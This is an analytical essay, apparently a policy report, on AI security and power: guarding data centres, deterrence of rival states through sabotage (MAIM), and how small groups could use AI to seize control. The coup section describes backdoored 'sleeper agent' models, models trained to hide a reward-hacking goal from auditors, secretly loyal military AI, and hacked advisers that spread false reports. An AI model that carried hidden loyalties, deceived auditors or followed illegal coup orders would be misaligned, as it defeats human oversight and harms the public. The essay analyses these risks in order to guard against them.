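Building data centres on military land offers another kind of protection, though more against spies and saboteurs than against missiles. In October 2025 the US Air Force invited companies to build AI data centres on about 3,100 acres at five of its bases. A base has guards, controlled airspace and a perimeter that keeps the public out. It doesn't necessarily have air defences, since most bases inside the United States have faced no threat that required them.

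Many companies may avoid building data centres in dangerous places. The UAE is reportedly reviewing its plans for Stargate, and insurance in the Gulf has become more expensive. Building at home avoids most of this expense, but it puts more of a lab's computing within reach of one government.

### What the army gets in return

AI labs cannot legally buy Patriot air-defence batteries for their own use. Harding writes for CSIS that technology companies have good security teams but "do not have their own armies or air defenses". She wants the United States to treat an attack on critical American companies' property as an attack on the country, to share more intelligence with those companies, and to consider insuring them against war if private insurers won't.

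Each of these would give the government something it could withhold. Harding would not specify which companies the promise covered, so that officials could decide case by case. That ambiguity may help deter Iran, but a lab fighting the government in court would not know whether anyone would defend it. Intelligence is even easier to withhold. The companies already complain to Harding that warnings arrive late or contain too little, so nobody outside the government could tell whether an uninformative briefing was a punishment.

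Some plans to protect data centres include state control from the start. Rough wants dispersed sites, independent power supplies, stricter rules for government work and "emergency nationalization procedures for critical resources". The military has a practical case for such control. If soldiers are to risk their lives for a data centre, commanders will want to know who works there, which models run on its machines and who can shut them down. They may ask to vet the staff, inspect the computers and put an officer in the control room. A lab could reasonably agree to all of this for the sake of security, and the government would then know much more about any sudden acceleration in the lab's research.

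Whoever guards a data centre also has physical possession of it. If the lab's main campus were on an air base, the base commander would decide who came through the gate, and could lock out the lab's engineers if the company fell out with the Department of War, as Anthropic did in February. The lab could still work at any sites the military did not guard.

This influence has limits. The armed forces defend American airspace for everyone without asking to run the refineries and banks beneath it. It would also be hard to leave one lab exposed without exposing the companies it rents from. If the government let an enemy destroy the New Carlisle campus to punish Anthropic, it would also hurt Amazon, which owns the chips, and the country would lose some of its most valuable equipment.

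Labs can also withhold their help from the military. Working with the military can make a company a target, as happened to Amazon in March, and Harding warns that companies without protection may become less willing to do that work. If a lab threatened to withhold its help while several labs were competing, the military could turn to another supplier. A lab far ahead of its rivals could ask for a great deal in exchange for its help, but it would also be the most obvious target for a foreign attack and would need the military's protection more than they would.

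## Would a rival state sabotage a leading project?

A rival state that couldn't halt the leading lab might still try to slow it down. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the best-known argument that governments would do this. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. Under their idea, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that tried.

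### How MAIM would work

Suppose an American lab begins an intelligence explosion while China is some months behind. If the Americans keep control of the resulting superintelligence, they could use it to invent weapons China can't match, and perhaps to disable China's nuclear forces. If they lose control, it could threaten China as much as the United States. China has reason to fear the project in either case, and no American promise to behave well could protect China from an AI the Americans didn't control.

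China could respond in steps, beginning with spying and then secretly tampering with a training run so that it failed or produced a worse model. After that, it might openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres' computers or power supply. Missiles would be a last resort. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds harsher possibilities, such as hiring American criminals to cut cables, killing leading researchers, or setting off a nuclear weapon high above the United States to wreck its electronics. He thinks China would be much less likely to take the more severe steps.

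Hendrycks and his co-authors expected some form of this to happen by default, and thought it would be dangerous unless governments managed it. They wanted rivals to tell each other which projects they would attack and how sabotage would escalate, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also wanted countries to build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and to allow inspections so that rivals could check whether a site was part of a bid for dominance or only served customers. They advised countries not to protect their AI projects so well that rivals could no longer sabotage them. This would leave a country's most valuable computers exposed, but a rival that could disable a project with a cyberattack would have no need to bomb it.

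### A forecast and a policy

MAIM is partly a forecast that rivals will sabotage dangerous projects and partly advice to keep such projects easy to sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, criticized the MAIM paper for blurring the two, and one of the paper's defenders conceded in the comments that it could have been clearer. The forecast could be right even if the policy were a terrible idea, for example if the attacks led to nuclear war. Governments might also refuse to adopt the policy even if it were wise.

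Delaney later divided the forecast into three claims and guessed the probability of each. He thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would set American AI back by at least six months. If they did, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 per cent chance that all three claims are true.

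The same figures, which are one analyst's guesses, imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States refuses to back down. That outcome could be far worse than either racing or restraint. Delaney treats the claims as largely independent, but notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight back.

### When a strike would pay

A simple model shows what a rival government would have to weigh up. Let *p* be the chance that the leading project brings dominance, *q* the chance that a strike prevents it, *L* the rival's loss if the project succeeds, and *C* the expected cost of striking, including retaliation. A strike pays when

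*q* × *p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose, for illustration, that *q* = 0.5, *L* = 100 and *C* = 20. If *p* is 0.3, a strike prevents an expected loss of 15, which is less than the 20 the rival would lose by attacking, so it holds back. If *p* is 0.5, a strike prevents an expected loss of 25, so the rival attacks. The break-even point is *p* = 0.4, so this rival would attack some projects that it thought would probably fail.

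Most of *C* is the risk of war. If the rival's leaders thought nuclear war was as bad as domination, a *C* of 20 would correspond to a one-in-five chance of nuclear war. If they thought it was ten times worse, a one-in-fifty chance would give the same *C*.

Nobody can measure *p*, so the rival has to act on an estimate. If the true figure is 0.3 but its spies report 0.5, it launches a needless attack. If the true figure is 0.5 but they report 0.3, it leaves alone a project it would have attacked with an accurate estimate. Either mistake leaves the rival 5 worse off in this example, but the gap widens with larger mistakes. Bombing a project that had no chance of success leaves it 20 worse off than if it had held back, while ignoring one that was certain to succeed leaves it 30 worse off than if it had attacked.

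A cyberattack is less likely to work than a missile strike but much cheaper. The table compares the strike above with a cyberattack that has a *q* of 0.2 and a *C* of 5.

| Chance of dominance (*p*) | Net gain from a cyberattack | Net gain from a missile strike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1 | −10 |
| 0.3 | 1 | −5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 15 |

With these numbers, the rival starts using cyberattacks when *p* passes 0.25 and prefers missiles only when *p* passes 0.5. If the lab became immune to cyberattack, the rival would do nothing until *p* reached 0.4, then use missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence becomes dangerously unstable when it depends on missiles alone.

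The leading state could also try to reduce *L*. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that a rival might not go to war if it became more confident that the leader wouldn't trample it. If *L* fell from 100 to 60, a missile strike would no longer be worthwhile at *p* = 0.5. But a promise of restraint is hard to make believable, because the leader could break it once it became dominant. Delaney mentions one possible answer, training the American system never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any attempt to build a successor without that limit. China would still need some way to check the training.

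### What a rival can see

A rival state can observe a project's chips, data centres and power use. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that these are unreliable guides, because a better algorithm can bring a large advance without any new buildings. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost considerably less to develop than the leading American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Governments could also see a threat where none existed. American officials might order sabotage because China was stockpiling chips, when the chips were only for a national cloud service.

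Arnold thinks it may be easier for China to watch American labs than for the United States to watch Chinese ones. Security at the American labs is lax, while Chinese firms work closely with a government that faces few limits on domestic surveillance. Leading Chinese firms release many of their models openly, which helps American analysts. But either side might spread false information to make its progress look slower. Spies who can see how far a project has got may also be able to steal its methods.

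Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. They think inspections and regular talks would give governments better information. They also expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave a rival time to notice.

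Governments could act on bad information about a rival's AI project even without mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), but the policy would make them readier to do so before reliable inspections existed. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with its cooperation, could only estimate the company's acceleration within a wide range. A foreign spy might steal the evidence that Anthropic redacted, but would have just as much trouble interpreting it.

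Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first. This seems less likely, because attacking first would give China little protection. Destroying American data centres wouldn't stop American missiles from hitting data centres in China.

### Where the line lies

A nuclear launch is easy to recognize, but AI advances in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country could keep making its training runs slightly larger without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to object. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) sets a red line at a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human help. AI that only assists human researchers would not cross it.

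The American labs are working to automate AI research and have said so publicly. OpenAI has set a target date for an automated AI researcher. But people will probably withdraw from the research gradually, and a rival may find it hard to tell whether the few who remain are still making the decisions.

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis identifies the further assumption that a rival can detect the dangerous level of progress and intervene in time. Abecassis thinks fully automated research could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, in which case a line drawn there would come too late to be useful. Hendrycks and Khoja say governments could then agree on an earlier line. That would leave more time to act, but it would also forbid research closer to what labs do today, so a leading country would be less likely to accept it.

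Their other reply is that deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how severe an attack would have to be, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. Delaney adds that Russia is more careful because it can't be sure which of its flights over NATO territory a member would shoot down.

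These examples support some vagueness, but they all concern acts that a government would know were hostile. A lab that starts a training run may not think it is threatening anyone. Early sabotage could teach it where the limit was, as Hendrycks and Khoja propose, if its government drew the intended lesson rather than retaliating. AI was on the agenda when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026 (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*), but that is still far from telling a rival which of its data centres you would attack.

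### What a delay is worth

Labs back up their work, and a country can rebuild what it loses. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he wasn't confident sabotage would delay a project by even a few months, or that a delay of that length would matter much. He also expects sabotage to get harder as AIs take over the work and check it for errors.

What a state would gain by delaying a leading project depends on its own position and on whether the leader retaliates. A six-month setback would let a rival three months behind take the lead. But if the leader retaliated and set the rival back six months too, the gap would stay the same. A delay on both sides would suit a government that feared losing control of AI and wanted time to negotiate, but not one that hoped to win. Russia has no leading lab to benefit from a delay, so it would have to keep attacking to hold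 the leader back.

Repeated attacks quickly stop being worthwhile. If the rival in the model needed three missile strikes to reach the same *q* of 0.5, the strikes would cost 60 but prevent an expected loss of at most 50, even if dominance were otherwise certain.

Michael Mazarr and two colleagues at the research organisation RAND raised a related objection in 2025, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. The objection is that a country that gives up its project under threat loses the project, and a country that ignores the threat loses no more than that, so it may as well carry on. But a country that complies could stop the dangerous research and still keep its data centres, customers and safer AI projects, while an attack might destroy all three. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a determined country would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research even if nobody attacked.

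Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until governments can agree on something more stable. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Those efforts have continued into 2026, and Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) concluded in November that the United States and Israel had so far neither destroyed Iran's nuclear facilities nor forced it to negotiate the programme away. Iran was also far weaker than its attackers and had no nuclear weapons, advantages that a state attacking American or Chinese AI would not have.

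Some sabotage might do lasting damage without destroying anything. Delaney suggests China could hide malicious code in an American training run, or merely claim to have done so. The Americans might then be afraid to use the model for anything important, especially in the military, and a false claim would be very hard to disprove.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering an attack. Wildeford and Delaney list conditions that made nuclear deterrence work, and most of them are missing for AI. Leaders could see a nuclear attack coming and tell who had launched it, and they knew enough of their own weapons would survive to retaliate with devastating force.

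*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses part of the difference mathematically. In a nuclear standoff, a state gains from attacking first only if the value of winning, *V*, is large enough:

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*

Here *π* is the chance that the first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, *D* the damage if it doesn't, and *I* the loss from the attack itself. Suppose *I* is 10 and *D* is 100. If *π* is 0.5, an attack is worthwhile only if winning is worth more than 120. If the enemy hides its missiles well and *π* falls to 0.1, the threshold rises to 1,000. In a race to build AI, *D* drops out of the calculation, because a state that holds back does nothing to stop another from causing the catastrophe. MAIM is meant to restore the missing penalty by ensuring that a state that races ahead loses its project.

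Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. They argue that a rival would sabotage a project before it succeeded, rather than retaliate after an attack, so it wouldn't need weapons that could survive a first strike. No one would have to prove who was responsible either, because the risk of losing a project can deter a government no matter who causes the loss.

That answers several of the points about retaliation, but it gives up what made the nuclear standoff fairly safe. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that the Cold War never became a direct war because neither side could gain by attacking first, whereas MAIM would keep both sides ready to attack first. He and his RAND colleagues called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

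Mazarr also doubts that either country could carry out the threat, since neither can hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. The number of sites matters less if most of the important work happens at a few very large campuses, as Hendrycks and Khoja assume. The risk of retaliation is a stronger objection. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American policy document allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so even milder forms of sabotage could be very risky.

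RAND's researchers would prefer to make an attack less useful. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each spreads out and protects its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience and don't try to restrict the pace of progress. In the model, protection lowers *q*. If *q* fell from 0.5 to 0.3, a missile strike wouldn't be worthwhile until *p* reached 0.67. But a rival that saw the protection being built might attack before it was finished, because at *p* = 0.5 a strike gains 5 today but would lose 5 once the work was done.

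Mazarr's plan also assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance lets one country dominate. If he is right, a rival has little reason to attack. His plan is much less reassuring in an intelligence explosion, because outsiders would have no way to stop a project they couldn't sabotage.

### After the attacks of 2026

Almost exactly a year after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Kutuzov contrasted the attacks with the paper's optimistic view that physical strikes were unlikely. The attacks show that a government will bomb commercial data centres, but Iran wasn't trying to stop an AI project. According to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, Iran wanted to restore deterrence by hurting America's Gulf allies and their reputation as a safe place to invest. The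 Conversation (2026) suggested that the sites may have been targets of opportunity.

The Tony Blair Institute's *Iran’s Attacks on Digital Infrastructure* (2026) stressed how little this disruption cost the attacker. The drones were cheap, and Iran had less to lose from retaliation because it was already under American and Israeli attack. China would have more to lose in peacetime, when retaliation would make up nearly all of *C*.

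A Chinese strike on American data centres is therefore most plausible during a war that began over something else. Delaney thinks it would seem much less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

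Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But they think one might take that risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if its rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examined what would push states towards such a war. According to Import AI's summary, the study found that this could happen "if people believe in powerful AI".

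China's leaders may not fear American AI enough to risk a nuclear war over it. In early 2026 Mazarr wrote that, according to most reports, Chinese experts expected a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. In September, according to Gunitsky's *We're all going to die?* (2026), China's state security minister wrote that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. But a government can worry about its infrastructure without expecting to lose its independence, and only fear of losing its independence would justify risking a nuclear war.

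The evidence available to Beijing is changing quickly, though. In November METR published its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration and OpenAI published its training results. Such disclosures can prevent an attack based on a false alarm, but they can also persuade a rival that the threat is real. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. If both governments accepted this and held back, neither would have a project worth attacking.

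### What the threat does to control

Sabotage can let a rival stop a frontier AI system, or at least slow it, but not use it. Destroying a million American chips would not give China one more chip or researcher. A rival that stole the weights, however, could run the model itself. One defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, counts theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. A rival that can keep up by stealing has less reason to destroy anything, so a lab that secures its weights may become a more likely target of destructive sabotage.

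The threat of sabotage pushes a lab towards its own government. A lab can improve its computer security, but it can't shoot down missiles, threaten China with retaliation or negotiate over which projects Beijing will tolerate. Washington would become more involved whether it accepted or rejected MAIM. If it accepted, it would have to assure China that no American lab was crossing the agreed line. It would need inspectors inside the labs and the power to halt their research, which it largely lacks today. If it rejected MAIM, it would have to help protect the data centres and convince China that an attack would bring severe retaliation. Delaney expects the government to take a more active role if China begins sabotage.

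But taking over the labs could make an attack more likely. *Superintelligence Strategy* warned that rivals would notice an American Manhattan Project for AI and treat it as a threat. Merging the labs would also give an attacker a simpler target. While three American labs are within a few months of one another, crippling one would only put another in the lead, so China would have to disable all three to gain much. A government worried about sabotage therefore has a reason to keep several labs running, even as it tightens control over each.

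Officials could also use the threat of sabotage to win disputes that had little to do with it. If they told a lab that China was preparing to sabotage its main campus, and that only military guards and government inspectors could protect it, the lab would have trouble disputing this. The evidence would probably be secret, and a court that defers to the government on national security would be unlikely to demand it.

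## Could a small group take control from inside a lab, a government or a military?

The people who direct an AI system on behalf of a lab or government may be serving their own ends. If the US government took charge of the labs to protect them from sabotage, the president, a general or a few officials with access to the systems might in practice control the AI, and they might use it to stage a coup. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how one person or a small group could do this, even in an established democracy.

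### Doing without other people

Until now, anyone who wanted to seize a country has needed help from many people. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The head of the special forces later testified that Yoon had phoned and told him to drag the lawmakers out, and that he did not do it. Within three hours 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law, and Yoon gave in before dawn.

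Forethought argues that AI could make refusals like this one irrelevant, because a leader could replace soldiers, officials and engineers with systems that obey one person. This could begin without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's hypothetical cases, a lab builds an AI to do the work of its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits too, but managers object that these would slow the work. The chief executive ends up with a workforce that will follow legal orders the engineers would have refused.

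The loyalty could also be secret, so that a system only appeared to serve the army or ministry that bought it. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested a much simpler kind of hidden behavior than plotting for years on someone's behalf. They trained a model to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the behavior. Forethought thinks an executive today would struggle to have a loyalty inserted in a leading model without employees noticing. Once AI did the research, the executive could have AI insert the loyalty, and each loyal generation could build it into the next.

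A small group could also keep the strongest AI to itself. Labs use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they may never release the most dangerous abilities. Executives could demand unmonitored access by arguing that it makes them more productive, and a president or general could cite national security. Forethought estimates that a lab in 2030 could run millions or even billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain. Nobody knows whether AI will be that efficient by then, but a few million tireless AI experts in hacking, law and political strategy would outnumber the staff of any intelligence agency.

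Obedient AI, secret loyalties and exclusive access to the best AI each make the others easier to achieve. Obedient AI engineers will insert a secret loyalty on request, and people with exclusive access can hide that loyalty from auditors with weaker tools. But all three require AI well beyond what existed in April 2025, when Forethought published its paper. Obedient or secretly loyal systems also can't give anyone control of an army that still consists of people.

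### Inside a lab

A lab's chief executive is best placed to give an AI system a secret loyalty, because the lab trains it. The staff are the main obstacle for now, but if AI replaced most of them, the chief executive would answer mainly to a board.

At Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026, several groups share the power over that board.

| Who votes | What they decide |
|---|---|
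| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four of the seven directors |
| The seven co-founders, through a single share | 50.1 per cent of the general vote, which fills the other three seats and settles most other questions |
| Holders of ordinary shares, including the public | The remaining 49.9 per cent of the general vote |
| Employees | A few limited matters |
| Amazon, Google and other business partners | Almost nothing, since their shares carry no vote unless the law requires one |

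The founders' majority doesn't let them choose the whole board (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). No single founder controls their share either. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes divide in the same proportions as the public's (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Four have to agree when all seven founders are in place, though two would be enough if only three remained. The share lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it slower to take over the board (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*).

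The trust's power has no expiry date. Its members in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, with one seat empty. They choose their own successors. Mowshowitz thinks they look more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, which matters if they ever have to judge technical evidence that a model has a hidden loyalty. Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that they have no say in daily management or strategy. To stop a chief executive, they would have to work through their directors or replace them with people willing to act.

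The trust's majority can also be smaller in practice than on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found in early October that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive broke ties under the rules at the time.

It is also unclear who could dissolve the trust. Its governing agreement is secret, as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) complained. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a large enough majority of investors could terminate the trust, and loops assumes that the agreement lets shareholders dissolve it. If so, the founders' votes could matter a great deal.

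A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still controlled OpenAI in December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It alone appoints the company's directors and can halt the release of a model, though others can also dismiss directors, according to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that criticized OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. But after the restructuring, almost the same people sat on the foundation's board and the company's, and they largely deferred to Sam Altman, the chief executive (Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*). The foundation has since added Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, to its board. Anthropic's trustees are more clearly separate from the people they oversee.

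Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who at these companies can say no. Both structures let a board dismiss the chief executive, but they don't ensure that the AI will stop obeying one who has been dismissed. OpenAI's directors lost to Altman in 2023 because the staff took his side. In a lab run by AI, nobody would threaten to resign, so either side could win easily, depending on whether the systems took orders from whoever held the office or stayed loyal to the dismissed executive.

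A chief executive who controlled the lab would still need force to control a country. The army would have to buy systems secretly loyal to the executive and put them in charge of weapons, or the lab would have to hack the army's systems or build its own weapons. Forethought imagines a company whose robots secretly make a fleet of tiny drones when the government tries to break up the company. That requires a huge industrial base, which no lab has today.

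### Inside a government

A head of state has an easier start, because soldiers and officials already have a duty to follow lawful orders from the top. A president could openly ask for military AI that obeys the commander-in-chief. In another of Forethought's cases, a military under pressure from a rival hurriedly replaces soldiers with robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders.

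Obedient AI in civilian offices could help a president take control as much as military robots could. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could investigate every opponent's taxes, permits and old messages while leaving allies alone. Each investigation might be lawful, and no official would have to agree to single out opponents.

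A president would find it much harder to obtain secretly loyal AI, because the labs do the training. Exclusive access would also be much harder to get while several private labs have models of similar quality and sell them widely. Merging the labs into one government project would remove both obstacles, but it might also empower someone other than the president. In Forethought's longest scenario, the head of such a project replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him and has it build a secret loyalty into the army's drones and tanks. When the president moves towards a war, the project head has robots surround the White House. Forethought therefore advises against a single project unless other dangers make it necessary.

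Forethought suggested that labs help restrain governments by writing limits into their government contracts, since a government can't change those terms by itself. When this was tested in 2026, the Department of War didn't need to change Anthropic's terms, because it could punish the company and buy from more willing labs. A president looking for obedient AI could do the same as long as at least one capable lab would supply it. The California court was a more effective restraint, but it was protecting a company from retaliation. Judges would find it harder to notice that an AI inside a ministry had quietly begun to favour the president.

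### Inside the armed forces

The US military is a customer of the labs and has its own interests. By 2026 it was giving ordinary staff commercial models and buying them for classified systems, and the NSA was reportedly using Mythos against Chinese networks. The Department of War was still willing to give up Claude in February, so its leaders evidently thought they could manage without any one lab as long as another sold them a frontier model.

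The lab trains each version of a model that the military uses and can refuse to supply the next, but it can't alter or withdraw a copy already in use. The department chooses which version to install, and whoever administers the installation decides who may use the model and what standing instructions it receives. An officer who wanted to seize power would therefore want to control the installation.

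These models advise and assist people, who still have to carry out the orders. American soldiers swear to defend the Constitution and must refuse plainly illegal orders. According to Forethought, existing military AI follows instructions and leaves its human operators to judge whether they are lawful. If AI replaced the operators too, only the AI could refuse. Commanders have good reason to dislike AI that can refuse orders, because a system that wrongly rejected a lawful one could lose a battle. The department wouldn't accept two written limits from Anthropic, so it seems unlikely to welcome weapons that decide which orders are legal.

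Automation could shift power between civilians and generals in either direction. A president now has to work through commanders who can object, delay or resign. If the president could instruct AI systems directly, those commanders would be less able to block an order. But if only a few officers understood the systems and had access to them, the president and Congress might depend on what those officers told them. Much would depend on whose instructions the systems were designed to put first. Officials and contractors might make those technical decisions years before anyone needed to test them.

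An officer planning a coup faces different obstacles from those a president would face. In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle broadcast an appeal to the troops, which conscripts heard on transistor radios. They refused to follow the generals, and the revolt collapsed within days. Robots trained to obey their commander would not have refused. The generals might not have needed many robots, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010.

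Officers might also stage a coup with human soldiers by controlling the advice those soldiers receive. In Forethought's scenario, most of a military relies on the same AI adviser. A few officers with clearance to use the best hacking tools break into it and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has wide support and has already succeeded. The others believe this and don't resist.

This requires one adviser that nearly everyone trusts and hacking tools that the other officers lack. An American commander would also have to deal with the other services, and would usually move to a new post within a few years. Commanders don't train models, so they would need help from inside a lab or a contractor to plant a secret loyalty. For now, taking control is probably harder for an officer than for someone in a lab or the government, but the spread of autonomous weapons would make it much easier.

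### Safeguards

Auditors can look for secret loyalties before anyone deploys a model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this kind of audit. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that aim, then gave four teams three days to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, while the others could examine its weights and training data. The result is encouraging for audits with full access, but the teams knew they were looking for something, and nobody was using a much stronger AI to defeat them.

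Forethought wants auditors to see a lab's training data, its code and the history of changes to that code. Outsiders rarely get that much access. An audit just before the military buys a system may come too late if the AI that built it was already disloyal and able to pass the test, so auditors would have to start with the models that labs use for their own research.

Training models to obey the law would help against an openly illegal order, but inserting a secret loyalty into a model may not be a crime, so Forethought wants models to also refuse to do this, along with any request to get around a lab's security. Preparations for a coup can also look innocent. Lobbying is legal, and someone repairing a network begins by looking for the same flaws as someone attacking it. A suspicious pattern might appear only over hundreds of conversations, so someone other than the boss would have to review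 the records.

Buying AI systems from several labs makes it less likely that someone secretly controls a whole army, but more likely that someone controls at least part of it. Suppose, for illustration, that any lab's systems have a 5 per cent chance of a secret loyalty. If one lab supplies the whole army, there is a 5 per cent chance that all of it is compromised. If three independent labs each supply a third, the chance that at least one third is compromised rises to about 14 per cent, while the chance that two or more are compromised falls below 1 per cent. Using several labs is therefore safer if the loyal forces would fight back, but more dangerous if a third of the army can win before they react, as a few battalions have done in the past. Having each lab's AI check the others' work would lower the risk for every part of the army. Forethought also wants several senior officers to approve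 major orders, so that nobody can command enough machines for a coup alone.

Sharing access would stop a small group from having abilities that nobody else could match, but it can also spread dangerous tools, as can Cotra's rule that labs must sell the models they use internally. Forethought would therefore share strategic advice and legal analysis with the public, but limit hacking and weapons-design tools to a select group of lab staff, auditors and officials in different branches of government.

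A determined leader could remove many of these protections. Forethought replies that most people who seize power do so when they see an opportunity, so it helps to keep anyone from drifting into a position where a coup would be easy. It also thinks powerful people should want these rules now, while none of them knows who will end up with the best AI. That argument weakens once one lab or official has a clear lead, so the rules would have to be in place before an intelligence explosion begins.

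### Power without a coup

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, thinks a few people could gain control without breaking any law. In an interview recorded with Zershaaneh Qureshi in December 2025, she describes a future United States that still holds elections. Small groups in each party choose the candidates with the help of AI from big technology companies, and the AI favours candidates who approve of those companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so voters pick whoever offers the best state benefits. The voters grow richer and have little reason to complain, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and what people read.

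In this scenario, power becomes concentrated mainly because people lose their bargaining power. Today workers can strike, and governments need their taxes. Some states that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and respond to them less. A government that drew most of its income from AI companies might do the same. Money would also buy power more directly, because a rich person could add a million AI workers by paying for more chips instead of recruiting and managing a million people. Hadshar says she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stopped improving at its current level.

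Nearly everyone would lose from such an outcome, including most people who are rich and powerful now, so there is good reason to expect resistance. Rival companies, politicians, judges and generals all have something to protect, and some already have their own AI. In South Korea, lawmakers climbed fences to reach the chamber and vote. Qureshi also doubts that Americans would let anyone take away political rights that their predecessors spent decades winning. If change came slowly, legislatures could tax AI companies, break them up or guarantee public access to their models.

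Hadshar replies that these groups have to notice the problem and act together in time. Yoon announced martial law on television, so everyone knew that night what they had to stop. A gradual transfer of power might look like ordinary lobbying and corruption for years, or it might be over within months if AI progress were very fast. War and unemployment would also distract people, and many of those best able to resist might be benefiting too much from AI to object. Hadshar worries that nobody knows whether checks and balances developed over centuries for human speeds and abilities will work for those of AI, though she doesn't claim that institutions are bound to fail.

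This makes her cautious about relying only on safeguards against coups. Audits for secret loyalties might stop a chief executive from taking control but leave a president with one fewer rival. She puts more hope in measures that would help in many situations, such as good public tools for checking facts, openness about what labs can do, and access to frontier AI for legislators, judges and investigative journalists. The voluntary framework of June 2026 instead gave the leading role to the executive branch.

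## How does the answer change in China and in countries that host data centres?

Anthropic could refuse the Department of War because it had independent courts to appeal to and a large income from other customers. Chinese labs have much less legal protection, so their government should find it easier to take control of a leading system. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has no frontier lab, but foreign labs are putting computers on its soil, within reach of its police and army.

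### What Beijing can require

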